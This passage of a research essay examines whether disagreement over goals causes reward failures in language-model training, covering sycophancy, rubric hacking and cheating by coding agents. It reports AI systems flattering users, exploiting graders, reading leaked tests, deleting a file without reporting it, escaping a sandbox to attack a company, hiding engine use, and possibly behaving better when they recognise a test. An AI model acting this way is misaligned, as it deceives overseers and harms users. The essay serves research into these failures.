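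Ghate and colleagues also gave each model a description of a user and asked it to choose the answer the user would prefer. Given only the relevant facts about the user, the best models were right more than 99% of the time. Given a full profile of about 200 statements on values and four on style, no model was right more than about 75% of the time. When one answer fitted the user's values and the other fitted their preferred style, the models chose the one that fitted the style more often, by an average of about 33 percentage points. They still favoured style when the profile had equal numbers of statements about values and style.

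*Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) found that how consistently a reward model scores answers also depends on the language of the prompt. A reward model built on the Chinese model Qwen was most consistent in Chinese, while ones built on Llama and Gemma were most consistent in English. The paper suggests that the mix of languages in the original training text is responsible.

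None of these studies compared contested questions with agreed ones, so they don't show that disagreement makes inherited leanings worse. It plausibly could, because evenly split votes do less to change any leanings the starting model already had.

### The GPT-4o update that flattered users

In April 2025, OpenAI released and then withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

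OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, each with its own weight. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Changing the weights can change which answer scores higher, just as giving replies more weight can rank an insult above a vacation photo in a social media feed.

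Before the release, OpenAI's automatic tests generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for flattery. It released the update because of the positive response from users, and later called that decision wrong.

The company began the release on Thursday, April 24, and completed it the next day. By Sunday it had decided that the model's behavior wasn't acceptable, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

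The goal was arguably contested, since people differ in how much warmth they want from a chatbot, and the users in the trial liked a version that the experts had doubts about. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week and that "a single default can't capture every preference."

The evidence for a poor signal is stronger. OpenAI's Model Spec, which it published to describe how its models should behave, already discouraged flattery, so the update failed by the company's own stated aim. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Fortune (2025) that the company had released a model whose goals clearly differed from the ones it wanted. A thumbs-up records how someone feels on reading an answer, and a person who enjoys hearing that quitting their job is a brilliant idea may feel differently a month later. Social media feeds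 involve a similar conflict between impulsive and thoughtful preferences, which can arise with only one user.

Better information about disagreement might not have prevented it. If nearly everyone pressed thumbs-up on flattering answers, the votes would have shown broad agreement.

### Predicting a spread of scores

When people disagree, a reward model could predict a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score. Siththaranjan and colleagues, who proved that ordinary reward models follow the Borda count, proposed such a model in 2023. It gives each answer a mean score and a variance, which is larger when opinions differ more.

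Pairwise choices alone give limited information about this spread. If one answer's mean score is 1 point higher and the difference between the two scores has a standard deviation of 1, that answer wins 84% of the time, the same as if the gap in means and the standard deviation were both 2. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) addresses this by adding rough labels of each answer's quality, such as good, normal or bad.

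Zhang and colleagues' reward model takes into account how strongly people prefer one answer to another. A sampled difference of less than 0.5 between two answers' scores counts as a tie, a difference from 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a significant one. They trained the model to match the proportions of people who gave each of these judgments. For HelpSteer2, they also built a model that predicts the chance of each rating from 1 to 5, and they count an answer as divisive if both a 1 and a 5 are likely.

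The test measured how often a model picked out the divided pair when given one divided and one agreed pair. Guessing would be right half the time. The ordinary reward models scored 0.458 on MultiPref and 0.482 on HelpSteer2, slightly worse than guessing. The best models with a spread scored 0.615 and 0.648, a gain of about 0.16 on each dataset, and their accuracy at predicting people's choices on MultiPref stayed at about 66%. But these models still picked the wrong pair more than a third of the time, so they can give only a rough warning that people disagree.

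A mean and a variance describe a bell curve with a single peak. If half of users would rate an answer 1 and the other half 5, the peak would be at 3, a rating nobody would give. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by using diffusion, the technique behind many image generators. The model starts with random noise and removes it in steps, guided by the prompt and answer, until a score remains. Repeating this 32 times gives 32 scores, which can form two or more clusters.

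The clusters partly matched real disagreement. The model produced separate clusters for 63.2% of answers that received both low and high helpfulness ratings, but also for 37.6% of answers whose ratings differed by at most one point.

The ratings suggest that disagreement is not a reliable sign of conflicting values. In HelpSteer2, people's scores differed by two or more points on 43% of answers for helpfulness and on 42% for correctness, which is much closer to a question of fact. In MultiPref, 87% of judgments about harmlessness were unanimous, perhaps because most of the requests were innocuous.

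Knowing the spread has some practical uses. When Wang and colleagues let their model skip the 30% of decisions with the most uncertainty, its accuracy on the rest rose by an average of 2.8 percentage points on one set of tests and by 4.6 to 7.3 points on another. When it had to answer every question, penalizing answers with a wide spread improved accuracy by less than 0.4 points. They also used the model to train a chatbot, which did slightly better than ones trained with two ordinary reward models. But they averaged the scores into a single number for that training, which removed the information about disagreement.

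### Which answer should the model give?

Even a perfect forecast of people's ratings wouldn't settle which answer to give. Consider again the woman whose health is failing because she looks after her father. One answer firmly advises her to move him into a care home. Suppose 60% of people rate it 5 and 40% rate it 1. Another answer sets out the case for each option, and everyone rates it 3.

| Rule for choosing | Firm advice | Balanced answer | Winner |
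|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average rating | 3.4 | 3.0 | Firm advice |
| Most people's favorite | 60% | 40% | Firm advice |
| Average minus 0.4 standard deviations | 2.6 | 3.0 | Balanced answer |
| Highest rating from the least satisfied group | 1 | 3 | Balanced answer |

Each rule uses the same complete information about how people differ. Choosing between the rules means deciding how much a majority's satisfaction should count against a minority's strong objection, which is itself a contested question. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) discusses what it would mean to align a model to "the people" if their preferences differ, and describes work showing that, under certain conditions, the best single model maximizes the average reward across types of users. But maximizing this average can require knowing each labeler's type, which developers often don't record.

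A model can also report the disagreement along with its answer. In *Aligning LLM Uncertainty with Human Disagreement in Subjectivity Analysis*, Lu, Ji and colleagues (2026) trained models to label texts as offensive or sarcastic and to state a confidence that matches the share of people who agree with the label. If 60% of people find a joke offensive, the ideal output is "offensive" with a confidence of 0.6. This is more honest than certainty, but a moderation system that deletes every joke labeled offensive would still delete this one.

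A chatbot has more freedom because it can give different people different answers or offer several at once. Chua and colleagues warn that even methods designed to respect diversity can select a single answer when others are also acceptable. Tailoring answers to each person avoids this when the choice affects only the person asking, as with the length of a reply about necklaces. The care home question is harder because an answer that suits the daughter's values also affects her father, who isn't part of the conversation.

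## Does reinforcement learning do worse on contested tasks than on agreed ones?

A developer who wants a chatbot to handle the care home question well has no answer key to train it on. They could train the model on tasks that have answer keys, such as math problems, and hope that its better reasoning carries over. Or they could write a rubric for good advice and reward the model for following it. Researchers have tested both approaches, but nobody seems to have compared contested tasks with agreed ones while keeping everything else the same.

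### Can models trained on right answers predict disagreement?

*Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) tested how training on tasks with right answers carries over to tasks where people disagree. It compared models from the DeepSeek-R1 family, whose reasoning comes from RLVR, with RLHF models of the same size and origin. Each model read a social media post or a pair of chatbot answers, along with the guidelines for human annotators, and estimated what share of people would choose a certain label, such as "hateful." If 60% of people called a post hateful and the model predicted 90%, its error was 30 percentage points.

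With five datasets, five sizes of model, and prompts with or without worked examples, there were 50 comparisons.

| Test | Comparisons in which the RLVR model did better |
|---|---|
| Random items: estimating how people split | 62% |
| Random items: telling which items divide people | 40% (not significant) |
| Random items: predicting the majority's label | 36% |
| Divided items: estimating how people split | 18% |

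The harm that RLVR appears to do on contested questions in the last row may simply reflect more extreme percentages from the RLVR models. On the divided items, the minority always made up between a third and half of the annotators, so a model that answered 50% every time would never have been wrong by more than 17 points. Both the RLVR and the RLHF models had average errors of 19 to 29 points. Extreme guesses reduce accuracy on such items but improve it on random ones, where people mostly agree. The RLVR models weren't significantly worse at telling which items divide people, a test that depends less on how extreme the guesses are.

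Reasoning itself doesn't seem to be the problem. RLHF models estimated the split on divided items better in 70% of comparisons when they reasoned step by step before answering. RLVR's disadvantage is mostly relative to RLHF models that reasoned this way. On four of the five datasets, without worked examples, the RLVR models had smaller average errors on divided items than RLHF models that answered immediately.

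Ni and colleagues also read 40 cases in which DeepSeek-R1 and its RLHF counterpart made different predictions. In 85% of them, R1's reasoning focused on the guidelines, as if everyone applied them the same way, while the RLHF model's reasoning took people's different backgrounds into account. The results also depended on what Ni and colleagues asked the models to predict. When they asked for the majority label instead of a percentage, the RLVR models predicted it better in 62.5% of comparisons.

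The experiment can't show what happens when developers train a model on contested tasks, because the RLVR training used tasks with a single right answer. Four of the five RLVR models also appear to be smaller models that DeepSeek trained to imitate R1 rather than training them with RLVR directly. And the items that divided annotators mix disagreements about values with disagreements about what a post means. Ni and colleagues left out items with only one dissenter, which removes many careless mistakes, but a post that annotators understood in two different ways would have stayed in.

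Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, compared models' performance on more and less contested questions directly. In 1,980 discussions, groups of five AI models debated 12 topics from citizens' assemblies. Each model rated arguments and ranked policies before and after. For every pair of models, Flechtner measured how similar their ratings were and how similar their rankings were, each as a correlation. The group's score is

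1 − 2 × (average gap between the two correlations).

If every pair had correlations of 0.8 for arguments and 0.3 for policies, the gap would be 0.5 and the score would be zero. The score is a perfect 1 if people differ over policies as much as they differ over the arguments, even if they disagree.

Discussion raised the models' scores only slightly, and mostly on tractable questions rather than ethically contested ones. But the models started with about a third of the diversity of human assemblies, so they had fewer differences to work through. The study didn't vary how developers had trained the models, so it can't show whether reinforcement learning is the cause.

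### Training on moral dilemmas

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Alignment Really Need Diversity?*, trained models on contested material itself. They used MoReBench, a set of moral dilemmas with a rubric for each, written by people. One part contains everyday dilemmas, and the other asks for reasoning within a named theory, such as utilitarianism. The reward was

r = (share of positive points earned) − (share of negative points incurred),

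so it ran from −1 to 1. To keep costs down, a small model trained to imitate GPT-5's verdicts did the grading.

Zhang and colleagues expected moral questions to suit training methods that preserve variety, because several answers can be defensible. They tested one, FlowRL, which aims to produce each answer with a probability proportional to exp(βr), where r is the answer's reward and β is a constant. If β is 10 and two answers have rewards of 0.8 and 0.7, the first should appear about 2.7 times as often as the second, or 73% of the time if these are the only answers. The other four methods they tested push the model toward whichever answer has the highest reward.

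| Training method | Qwen, dilemmas | Qwen, theories | Llama, dilemmas | Llama, theories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| PPO | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| GRPO | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| REINFORCE++ | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| DAPO | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| FlowRL (preserves variety) | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.72 |

DAPO beat FlowRL every time, but PPO and GRPO never did. The four score-maximizing methods differ from one another more than DAPO differs from FlowRL, so the results may depend more on the details of each algorithm than on variety.

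Zhang and colleagues also collected 500 high-scoring answers to each of several questions and plotted them so that answers with similar meanings were close together. In the six cases they show, the math solutions formed several clusters, while the moral answers gathered in one. They concluded that moral reasoning doesn't necessarily need methods that preserve variety, at least with rewards like these.

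One objection is that the rubric had settled the dispute before training began. Suppose a rubric for the care home question gives three points for considering the father's wishes and one for considering the daughter's health. People could argue about those weights, but the training algorithm receives only the final score. Training is no harder with this rubric than with one that reverses the weights.

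MoReBench's rubrics are more open than that, because they score the considerations and trade-offs in an answer and leave room for different conclusions. But they still determine which considerations count, so answers that cover them all will tend to look alike. In one dilemma, a fashion brand offers a blogger career opportunities in return for praising a poor dress. Zhang and colleagues print six answers to it from three training methods. All six weigh the pros and cons of both options, then recommend writing an honest but constructive review and speaking to the brand privately.

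That may be a compromise most people would accept, in which case this dilemma wasn't very contested. Or the rubric may have rewarded a balanced format that nobody especially wanted. The scores can't distinguish these explanations, because they come from the same kind of rubric as the reward. Researchers could test this by having groups with different moral priorities write separate rubrics, training a model on each, and asking every group to judge all the models.

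The two halves of the benchmark also offer a rough test of the hypothesis. Telling a model to reason as a utilitarian removes much of the dispute over which values should count, so the theory questions should be less contested than the open dilemmas. Yet DAPO raised Qwen's score by 0.30 on the dilemmas and 0.31 on the theories, and Llama's by 0.25 on both. Contestedness made almost no difference to how well the models learned the rubric. But the grader agreed with GPT-5 on only 69% of verdicts for the theories, compared with 87% for the dilemmas, and this weaker grading could have hidden an advantage for the less contested questions. The scores also measure how well the models learned the rubric, not whether they give good advice.

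### Careless graders and incomplete rubrics

A model can score well on a rubric and still give bad answers, either because the grader awards points by mistake or because the rubric leaves out something important. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured these separately. They trained a small Qwen model on medical and science questions, each with its own rubric. In some runs the grader was GPT-4o-mini, a cheap model whose verdicts matched those of a panel of three leading models 83% of the time in medicine and 76% in science. In other runs it was GPT-OSS-120B, whose verdicts matched the panel's 92% of the time.

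Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria for which the grader had only just started to give credit. They then calculated

exploitation rate = (weight of new credits that the whole panel rejects) / (weight of all new credits).

If a model newly earns credit on ten equally weighted criteria and all three panel members reject four of those credits, the rate is 40%. The measure probably underestimates the problem, because a credit counts toward the rate only if all three members reject it.

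| Grader during training | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak (GPT-4o-mini) | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong (GPT-OSS-120B) | stayed at 15–21% | stayed at 19–28% |

By the end of training with the weak grader, the model was mostly learning to collect points it hadn't earned. Its score on HealthBench, a separate medical test, peaked at step 200 and then lost a quarter of its gain. Larger models showed the same rise in exploitation of the grader. In about a third of the false credits, a criterion required two things and the grader gave credit when the response met only one.

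Even with a better grader, training produced answers that judges preferred only when they used the rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare answers from before and after training with the strong medical grader. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when they had the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they didn't. On seven-point scales, training improved completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

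Even the judges without the rubric had instructions to pay special attention to accuracy and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully correct answer. Their verdicts therefore partly reflect different priorities from the rubric's, rather than a neutral view of quality. All the judges were AI models, and each setting had only one training run.

### Did the rubrics leave things out because of a dispute?

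About 90% of the weight in the rubrics went to things an answer should include, such as a fact or a disclaimer. Less than 9% went to checking that claims were true or that the answer avoided something bad. As one might expect, the trained model wrote longer answers that contained more claims and more false ones.

Software generated these rubrics from sample answers, so their omission of accuracy didn't come from a dispute over whether accuracy matters. That makes this a poor example of a contested goal producing a bad reward. Doctors and patients may disagree about how much detail an answer needs, but neither group wants invented medical facts.

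Oversight and the difficulty of the task are better explanations. Someone writing a rubric can list six symptoms that an answer should mention, but can't list every false statement it might contain. The rubrics that physicians wrote for HealthBench have a milder version of this problem, with 76% of the weight on things to include and 22.5% on errors and things to avoid.

Conciseness is closer to a contested goal, but people who disagree about the length of an answer often differ only in taste or in how much time they have. Mahmoud and colleagues' results show that rubric rewards can fail badly when people largely agree about the goal. They don't show whether contested goals would make the failure worse.

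### Remedies for hacked rubrics

Several groups have since tried to make rubric rewards harder to exploit. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) ignored a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each training step. A trick that satisfies one criterion, such as opening every answer with a summary, then earns points only some of the time.

A stronger judge that played no part in training also scored the models. When a model was trained with the full rubric, its score from this judge on science questions fell 21.5 points from its peak, even as the training judge's scores kept rising. With half the criteria missing at each step, the score fell 16.4 points. Dropping criteria raised the average score over the later part of training by up to 7 points on science questions and 3 on medical ones. Dropping 60% was slightly worse than dropping none.

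This remedy works less well when criteria in a rubric overlap. If two criteria both reward clear organization and each has an independent 50% chance of being dropped, both are dropped only 25% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried dropping similar criteria together, which worked better.

Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, added criteria one at a time instead, giving half the weight to the newest. When they trained models to write stories using a single criterion, such as plot coherence, performance on that criterion kept improving, but the overall quality of the stories peaked after about 100 steps and then declined. They therefore introduced a new criterion every 100 steps. They also had a copy of the original model compare pairs of stories instead of scoring them individually. Three professional annotators preferred the resulting stories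 to the original model's 70.5% of the time. Because tastes in fiction differ, this is encouraging evidence that a rubric reward can produce something many people like. Random dropping had mixed results in the same study, improving the win rate on one writing test and lowering it on another.

Other remedies target inconsistent grading. *RAR^2* (2026) grades each answer several times on every criterion. If a criterion passes one answer five times out of five and another answer zero times, the difference between them is probably real. If the passes are three out of five and two out of five, it may be luck. The reliability of the average of K verdicts is

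ρ = Kφ / (1 + (K − 1)φ),

where φ is the correlation between repeated verdicts on the same answer. If φ is 0.2, a single verdict has a reliability of 0.2, and the average of five has a reliability of about 0.56. The method drops criteria that probably fall below 0.5.

More than 40% of the signals from the grading criteria were unstable during training on HealthBench, and filtering them out raised the smaller model's score from 46.2% to 49.7%. But making the grader more stable by having it always give its most probable verdict reduced its agreement with experts by more than 15%.

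One remedy, POW3R, has had mixed results. It gives more weight to criteria that separate a model's answers, and it beat the plain rubric in *RAR^2* but did worse than it in *Rubric Dropout*. This may be because *RAR^2* tested on new questions from the same benchmarks as the training questions, whereas *Rubric Dropout* used a different benchmark and averaged over late training, when hacking was worst. At its best point in training, POW3R did about as well on that benchmark as the plain rubric.

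*Judging the Judges* (Liu, Harrington and colleagues, 2026) kept the rubrics fixed and changed the grader. With five different graders, the trained model's HealthBench score ranged from 0.296 to 0.339, compared with 0.257 before training. The lowest of these scores was therefore only about half the improvement of the highest. Averaging two graders' scores gave 0.307, and also ignoring the roughly 5% of answers on which they disagreed most raised the result to 0.347. In the paper's case studies, graders disagreed mainly because one was stricter than the other, not because the criteria were unclear.

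These methods treat disagreement as noise, which is reasonable if one grader is careless. But if graders disagree because the question is contested, dropping the disputed answers reduces training's influence on those questions. *RAR^2* allows developers to protect a criterion from its filter for "normative reasons," but somebody has to decide which criteria to protect.

A newer scoring method, from Yazdani, Souri and colleagues' *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026), makes the stronger assumption that all the criteria are evidence about a single underlying quality, much as exam questions can all measure skill at algebra. The method gained 2.8 to 5.6 points on hard medical and science criteria. But Gallie's bowling fans disagree because speed and direction are different virtues, and no single scale of "good bowling" could rank the teams to everyone's satisfaction.

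Rotating the criteria partly resembles a remedy from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, which is to keep changing the reward so that it covers whatever matters most at the time. But dropping or reordering criteria can't add one that the rubric's author left out, and none of these methods changes who writes the rubric.

### Has anyone varied disagreement alone?

No published study appears to have tested the misspecification claim directly. To do so, researchers would have to train the same model for equally long on contested questions and on agreed ones that a grader can mark just as accurately. They would then have to ask people with different values whether the answers had improved.

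Several studies have varied the accuracy of the score while keeping the goal the same. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) replaced correct answers in math and science training with wrong ones. Qwen models kept their gains with up to 70% of the labels corrupted, but Llama models were less robust. Reinforcement learning can therefore work despite many scoring errors, at least when a right answer exists. This may not be true of contested tasks, where people would still disagree even if every error were removed.

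In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) added a known bias to an ordinary grader, such as a bonus for answers that praise themselves. They recorded the score with and without the bonus, so they could see when the model began to exploit it. This happened in six of eight settings, between steps 68 and 478. The model tended to find a trick sooner if the trick was already common in good answers. A similar design could test the hypothesis by replacing the bonus with the preferences of one side in a real dispute, then measuring how the answers changed for the other side.

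*Autorubric* (2026) compared how often disagreement arose over different kinds of criteria, but didn't vary the disagreement itself. Disagreement arose on 27.9% of verdicts about critical analysis, which asks for judgments of strengths and weaknesses, compared with 21.5% overall. That fits the idea that evaluative criteria are more contested. But the rate was 36.7% for criteria about quantities, where values should matter least. There were only 30 of those verdicts, so the difference could be chance.

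A side result from Motwani and colleagues may be the closest thing to the missing experiment. They trained and tested models on all of HealthBench, and separately on a part of it where several medical professionals had approved each criterion. If disagreement about criteria makes rewards worse, training should have helped more on that part.

| Training method | Gain on all of HealthBench | Gain on the agreed part |
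|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rubric reward | 8.3% | 7.5% |
| Separate rubric for each question | 13.5% | 10.5% |
| Criteria added gradually, answers scored individually | 13.4% | 23.9% |
| Criteria added gradually, answers compared in pairs | 14.6% | 25.4% |

Two methods gained much more on the agreed part, and two gained slightly less. The two parts also use different criteria, and those for the agreed part are probably easier to grade. Even if every method had gained more on the agreed part, the reason could have been easier grading rather than agreement.

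## Does outcome training also fail when everyone agrees on the goal?

If disagreement were the main reason rewards fail, training should usually go well on tasks where everyone wants the same thing. Programming comes close to this. Programmers argue about style and which features to build, but the company that orders a payroll program, the engineer who writes it and the staff who are paid through it all want it to calculate wages correctly.

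Agreement on the goal didn't prevent one of the best-known early failures. In 2016 OpenAI trained an agent on a boat-racing video game that gave points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It scored about 20% more than human players on average, even though it crashed into other boats, caught fire and never finished the race.

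### How often coding models cheat

Models still behave this way, though the measured rate depends heavily on the test. Researchers have run several tests on one 2026 model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* covers exercises from the UK's AI Security Institute in which a model must find hidden strings of text in a simulated computer system by a permitted route. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) left the solutions and grading tests for 89 coding tasks where the model could open them, and used software to record whether it did. They also ran the model on two older benchmarks, EvilGenie and ImpossibleBench. The tests in ImpossibleBench contradict the instructions, so a model can pass only by ignoring what it was asked to do.

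| Test | How often GPT-5.6 Sol cheated |
|---|---|
| EvilGenie | 2% or less |
| AI Security Institute exercises | 12.6% |
| Leaked solutions, after a general request not to cheat | 15.9% |
| Leaked solutions, no request | 34.5% |
| ImpossibleBench | 78% or more |

The four other models the institute tested cheated in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs. Explicit rules help some models more than others. When Roth and colleagues told GPT-5.6 Sol not to open files containing solutions or tests, it never did. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro opened the folder in 16.3% of tasks even when told not to read it.

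Some of these cases are not clearly cheating. Claude Opus 5 read the solution to one task, said so in its final report and offered to start again without it. An engineer who finds working code in a company folder would often be right to use it, so reading the solution is a failure only if the task is meant to test the model.

Failures on agreed goals aren't necessarily milder than the ones in feeds or courts. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped from their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Faisal (2026) writes in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board while looking for ways to deceive the test's automatic scorer.

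### Do the newest models cheat less?

In early December 2026, several news sites reported that the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models cheat much less than their rivals. Their figures come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public collection of safety tests that the AI security company Gray Swan launched on December 1. Its reward hacking test puts each model through 25 scenarios. In one example, an agent that was supposed to free up disk space deleted a large file that another team was still using, and didn't report it.

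The table combines figures from the tracker's front page with others that Faisal took from it.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
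| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Newer models cheated less than older ones from the same company. Opus 5.5 cheated less than a third as often as Opus 5, and the Gemini 4 models cheated much less than Gemini 3.8 Flash. The estimates are rough, and the true rate for Opus 5.5 could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2% to 7.8%.

A low cheating rate could also mean that a model has learned to recognize tests. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment on a task where Fable 5.2 cheated 34% of the time. Adding one line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agents' behavior lowered the rate to 7%. The same line lowered the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. On a wider set of tasks, peralice found that Opus 5.5 cheated about 30% of the time, far above its rate on the tracker.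 The work took a few days and peralice calls it very tentative, but it is a reason not to treat the problem as solved.

### Tests that reward wrong programs

Benchmarks like these measure finished models. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) examines whether the rewards used in training were at fault. It studies tasks that developers use to train and test coding models, each with a bug report, a test suite and a reference fix written by a human programmer. Rajan asked AI models to write fixes that would pass the tests without solving the problem. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote code that passed the tests but behaved differently from the reference fix on 22.4% of 49 tasks, and the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so on 57.8%.

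Not every difference is an error, and the rates were 8.2% and 21.8% when counting only differences on inputs that the bug report mentioned. Those models were also trying to fool the tests, and a model in training may not find the same tricks.

Rajan therefore also looked at examples that developers had selected because the code passed its tests, then used to train an open coding model. Among 873 examples whose code differed from the reference fix, an AI reviewer judged 60 (6.9%) to be wrong. One program detected the random numbers in the tests and looked up the answers in a built-in table.

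It is less clear how much damage such rewards do. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained two copies of a small model on the same 250 programming problems, one with about three tests per problem and the other with about a hundred different ones. The short test suites often rewarded programs that the long ones would have rejected, and nearly half of those programs had real bugs. Yet after 400 training steps, the two copies' pass rates on new problems differed by only 0.2 percentage points. The untrained model already made the same mistakes, and training on the short suites didn't make them more common. This is good evidence that a misspecified reward doesn't always worsen behavior, although larger models or longer training could give different results.

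*The Verification Horizon* (2026), by the Qwen Team, which develops Alibaba's language models, describes a larger project in which stronger models had more ways to cheat. The team trained agents to fix bugs in real software. It had deleted later versions of the software, which might contain the answer, and cut off internet access where a task didn't need it. Agents still looked for published solutions, and runs in which they retrieved one passed 72% of the time, compared with 60% overall.

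The team then added two checks. An AI judge removed tasks whose instructions were unclear or whose tests didn't match the instructions, and a monitor looked for shortcuts in an agent's sequence of commands. On three sets of tasks, the share solved by cheating fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, while the share solved honestly rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. The total pass rate fell from about 69% to 61%, so the model would have seemed worse to anyone who watched only the score.

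These results show that developers can repair a bad reward for an agreed goal, but the Qwen Team argues that no fixed reward stays effective as models improve, because stronger models find new gaps between the tests and what the user wanted. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell similarly concluded from their model that developers should keep updating the reward. In programming, at least, developers rarely have to settle a dispute about values to do so.

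### Legal questions with known answers

Many legal questions are contested, but lawyers would agree on the answers to some. For example, whether a US federal court can hear a dispute between private parties often depends on which states they live in and how much money is at stake.

Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, trained a Qwen model on 16 types of yes-or-no legal question. They had the right answers, but deliberately left them out of the reward and paid the model for sounding like a lawyer. For each response, they measured how far the number of citations, the number of legal terms and the length were above or below the untrained model's average, in standard deviations. The reward was

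r = 1.0 × citations + 0.7 × legal terms + 0.3 × length.

A response one standard deviation above average on all three would score 2.0, whether or not it was correct. The bare response "Answer: Yes" scored about −1.1.

Accuracy on 84 questions fell from 50% to 33% between steps 15 and 45 of a 476-step run, while the reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09. By the end of the run, accuracy on a larger set of 320 questions had fallen from 50% to 7.2%.

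The model may not have become worse at law. It gave a properly formatted answer 90% of the time before training and 10.9% of the time afterward. When it did answer, it was right 65.7% of the time, up from 55.6%, though only about 35 responses after training contained an answer. A likely explanation is that the reward encouraged responses longer than the model's limit of 256 tokens (pieces of words). The instructions asked for the answer at the end, so a response that reached the limit would be cut off before giving it. Sahoo and Shenk couldn't tell how much of the fall this explains, and they ran the experiment only once, on one model.

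The experiment is a clear counterexample to the idea that agreed goals are safe, but it is artificial because few developers who had an answer key would ignore it completely. *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs* (2026) describes a more realistic case, in which training kept the main rewards for legal tasks and added one for citing genuine statutes. Under an ordinary training method, the model still learned to exploit the added reward. When a different method changed how that reward was scheduled, the model earned less of it but did better on the legal task.

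Sahoo and Shenk suggest simple fixes, such as rewarding correct answers, asking for the answer first, and counting only citations that appear in a database of real cases. They haven't tested these, but none requires people to agree on what justice is.

### A chess player that used an engine

*Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined* (Hoang, 2026) repeated an earlier experiment in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra played chess against a very strong program. The prompt said that the test would measure "your ability to play chess," and that only a win would score. The model had access to a chess engine, a program that calculates good moves. It used the engine in all 20 games, won 19 and drew one, and never mentioned the engine in its final reports.

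Hoang then added a file that defined "your own ability" as working out moves from one's own knowledge and reasoning. In five new games, the model read the definition, never used the engine, and lost every time.

This looks like an unclear instruction, not a contested goal. People's chess ability normally doesn't include computer help, but developers train models to use tools, so a model's "ability" could include them. Specifying the meaning in the prompt would resolve the disagreement, whereas in the care home case a clearer instruction would only hide it.

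Five games is a small sample. If the model's true rate of engine use with the definition were 45%, it would still avoid the engine in all five games about 5% of the time (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). But a fall from 20 out of 20 is too large to be luck, and further tests gave similar results. Hoang tried 41 shorter wordings and ran the five most promising ones in ten new games each. The model never used the engine with three of these wordings, used it in one game with the fourth, and used it in three games with the fifth. All these results come from one model on one task.

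They also don't show that the original behavior was innocent. The model's failure to mention the engine is some evidence that it was hiding something, though it might have left it out as unimportant. The commenter Brendan Long objected that someone using AI for real work can't try every wording to find one that produces the intended behavior. That is a serious safety problem, but it would exist even if everyone shared the same values.

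### Medical cost as a measure of need

The software that chose patients for extra care by predicting their medical costs is a real case of a bad proxy for a largely agreed goal. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) found that its cost predictions were about equally accurate for Black and white patients. But a Black patient cost about $1,800 a year less than a white patient with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because of unequal access to care.

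At the score that automatically qualified patients for the program, Black patients therefore had about 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients. If equally sick patients had been equally likely to qualify, Black patients would have made up 46.5% of those selected instead of 17.7%.

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained new versions on different labels. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group in the version that predicted total costs and 26.7% in the version that predicted the number of active chronic conditions. They also worked with the software's manufacturer, which confirmed the bias in data on about 3.7 million patients. A new label that combined health and costs reduced the excess illness among Black patients with a given score by 84%.

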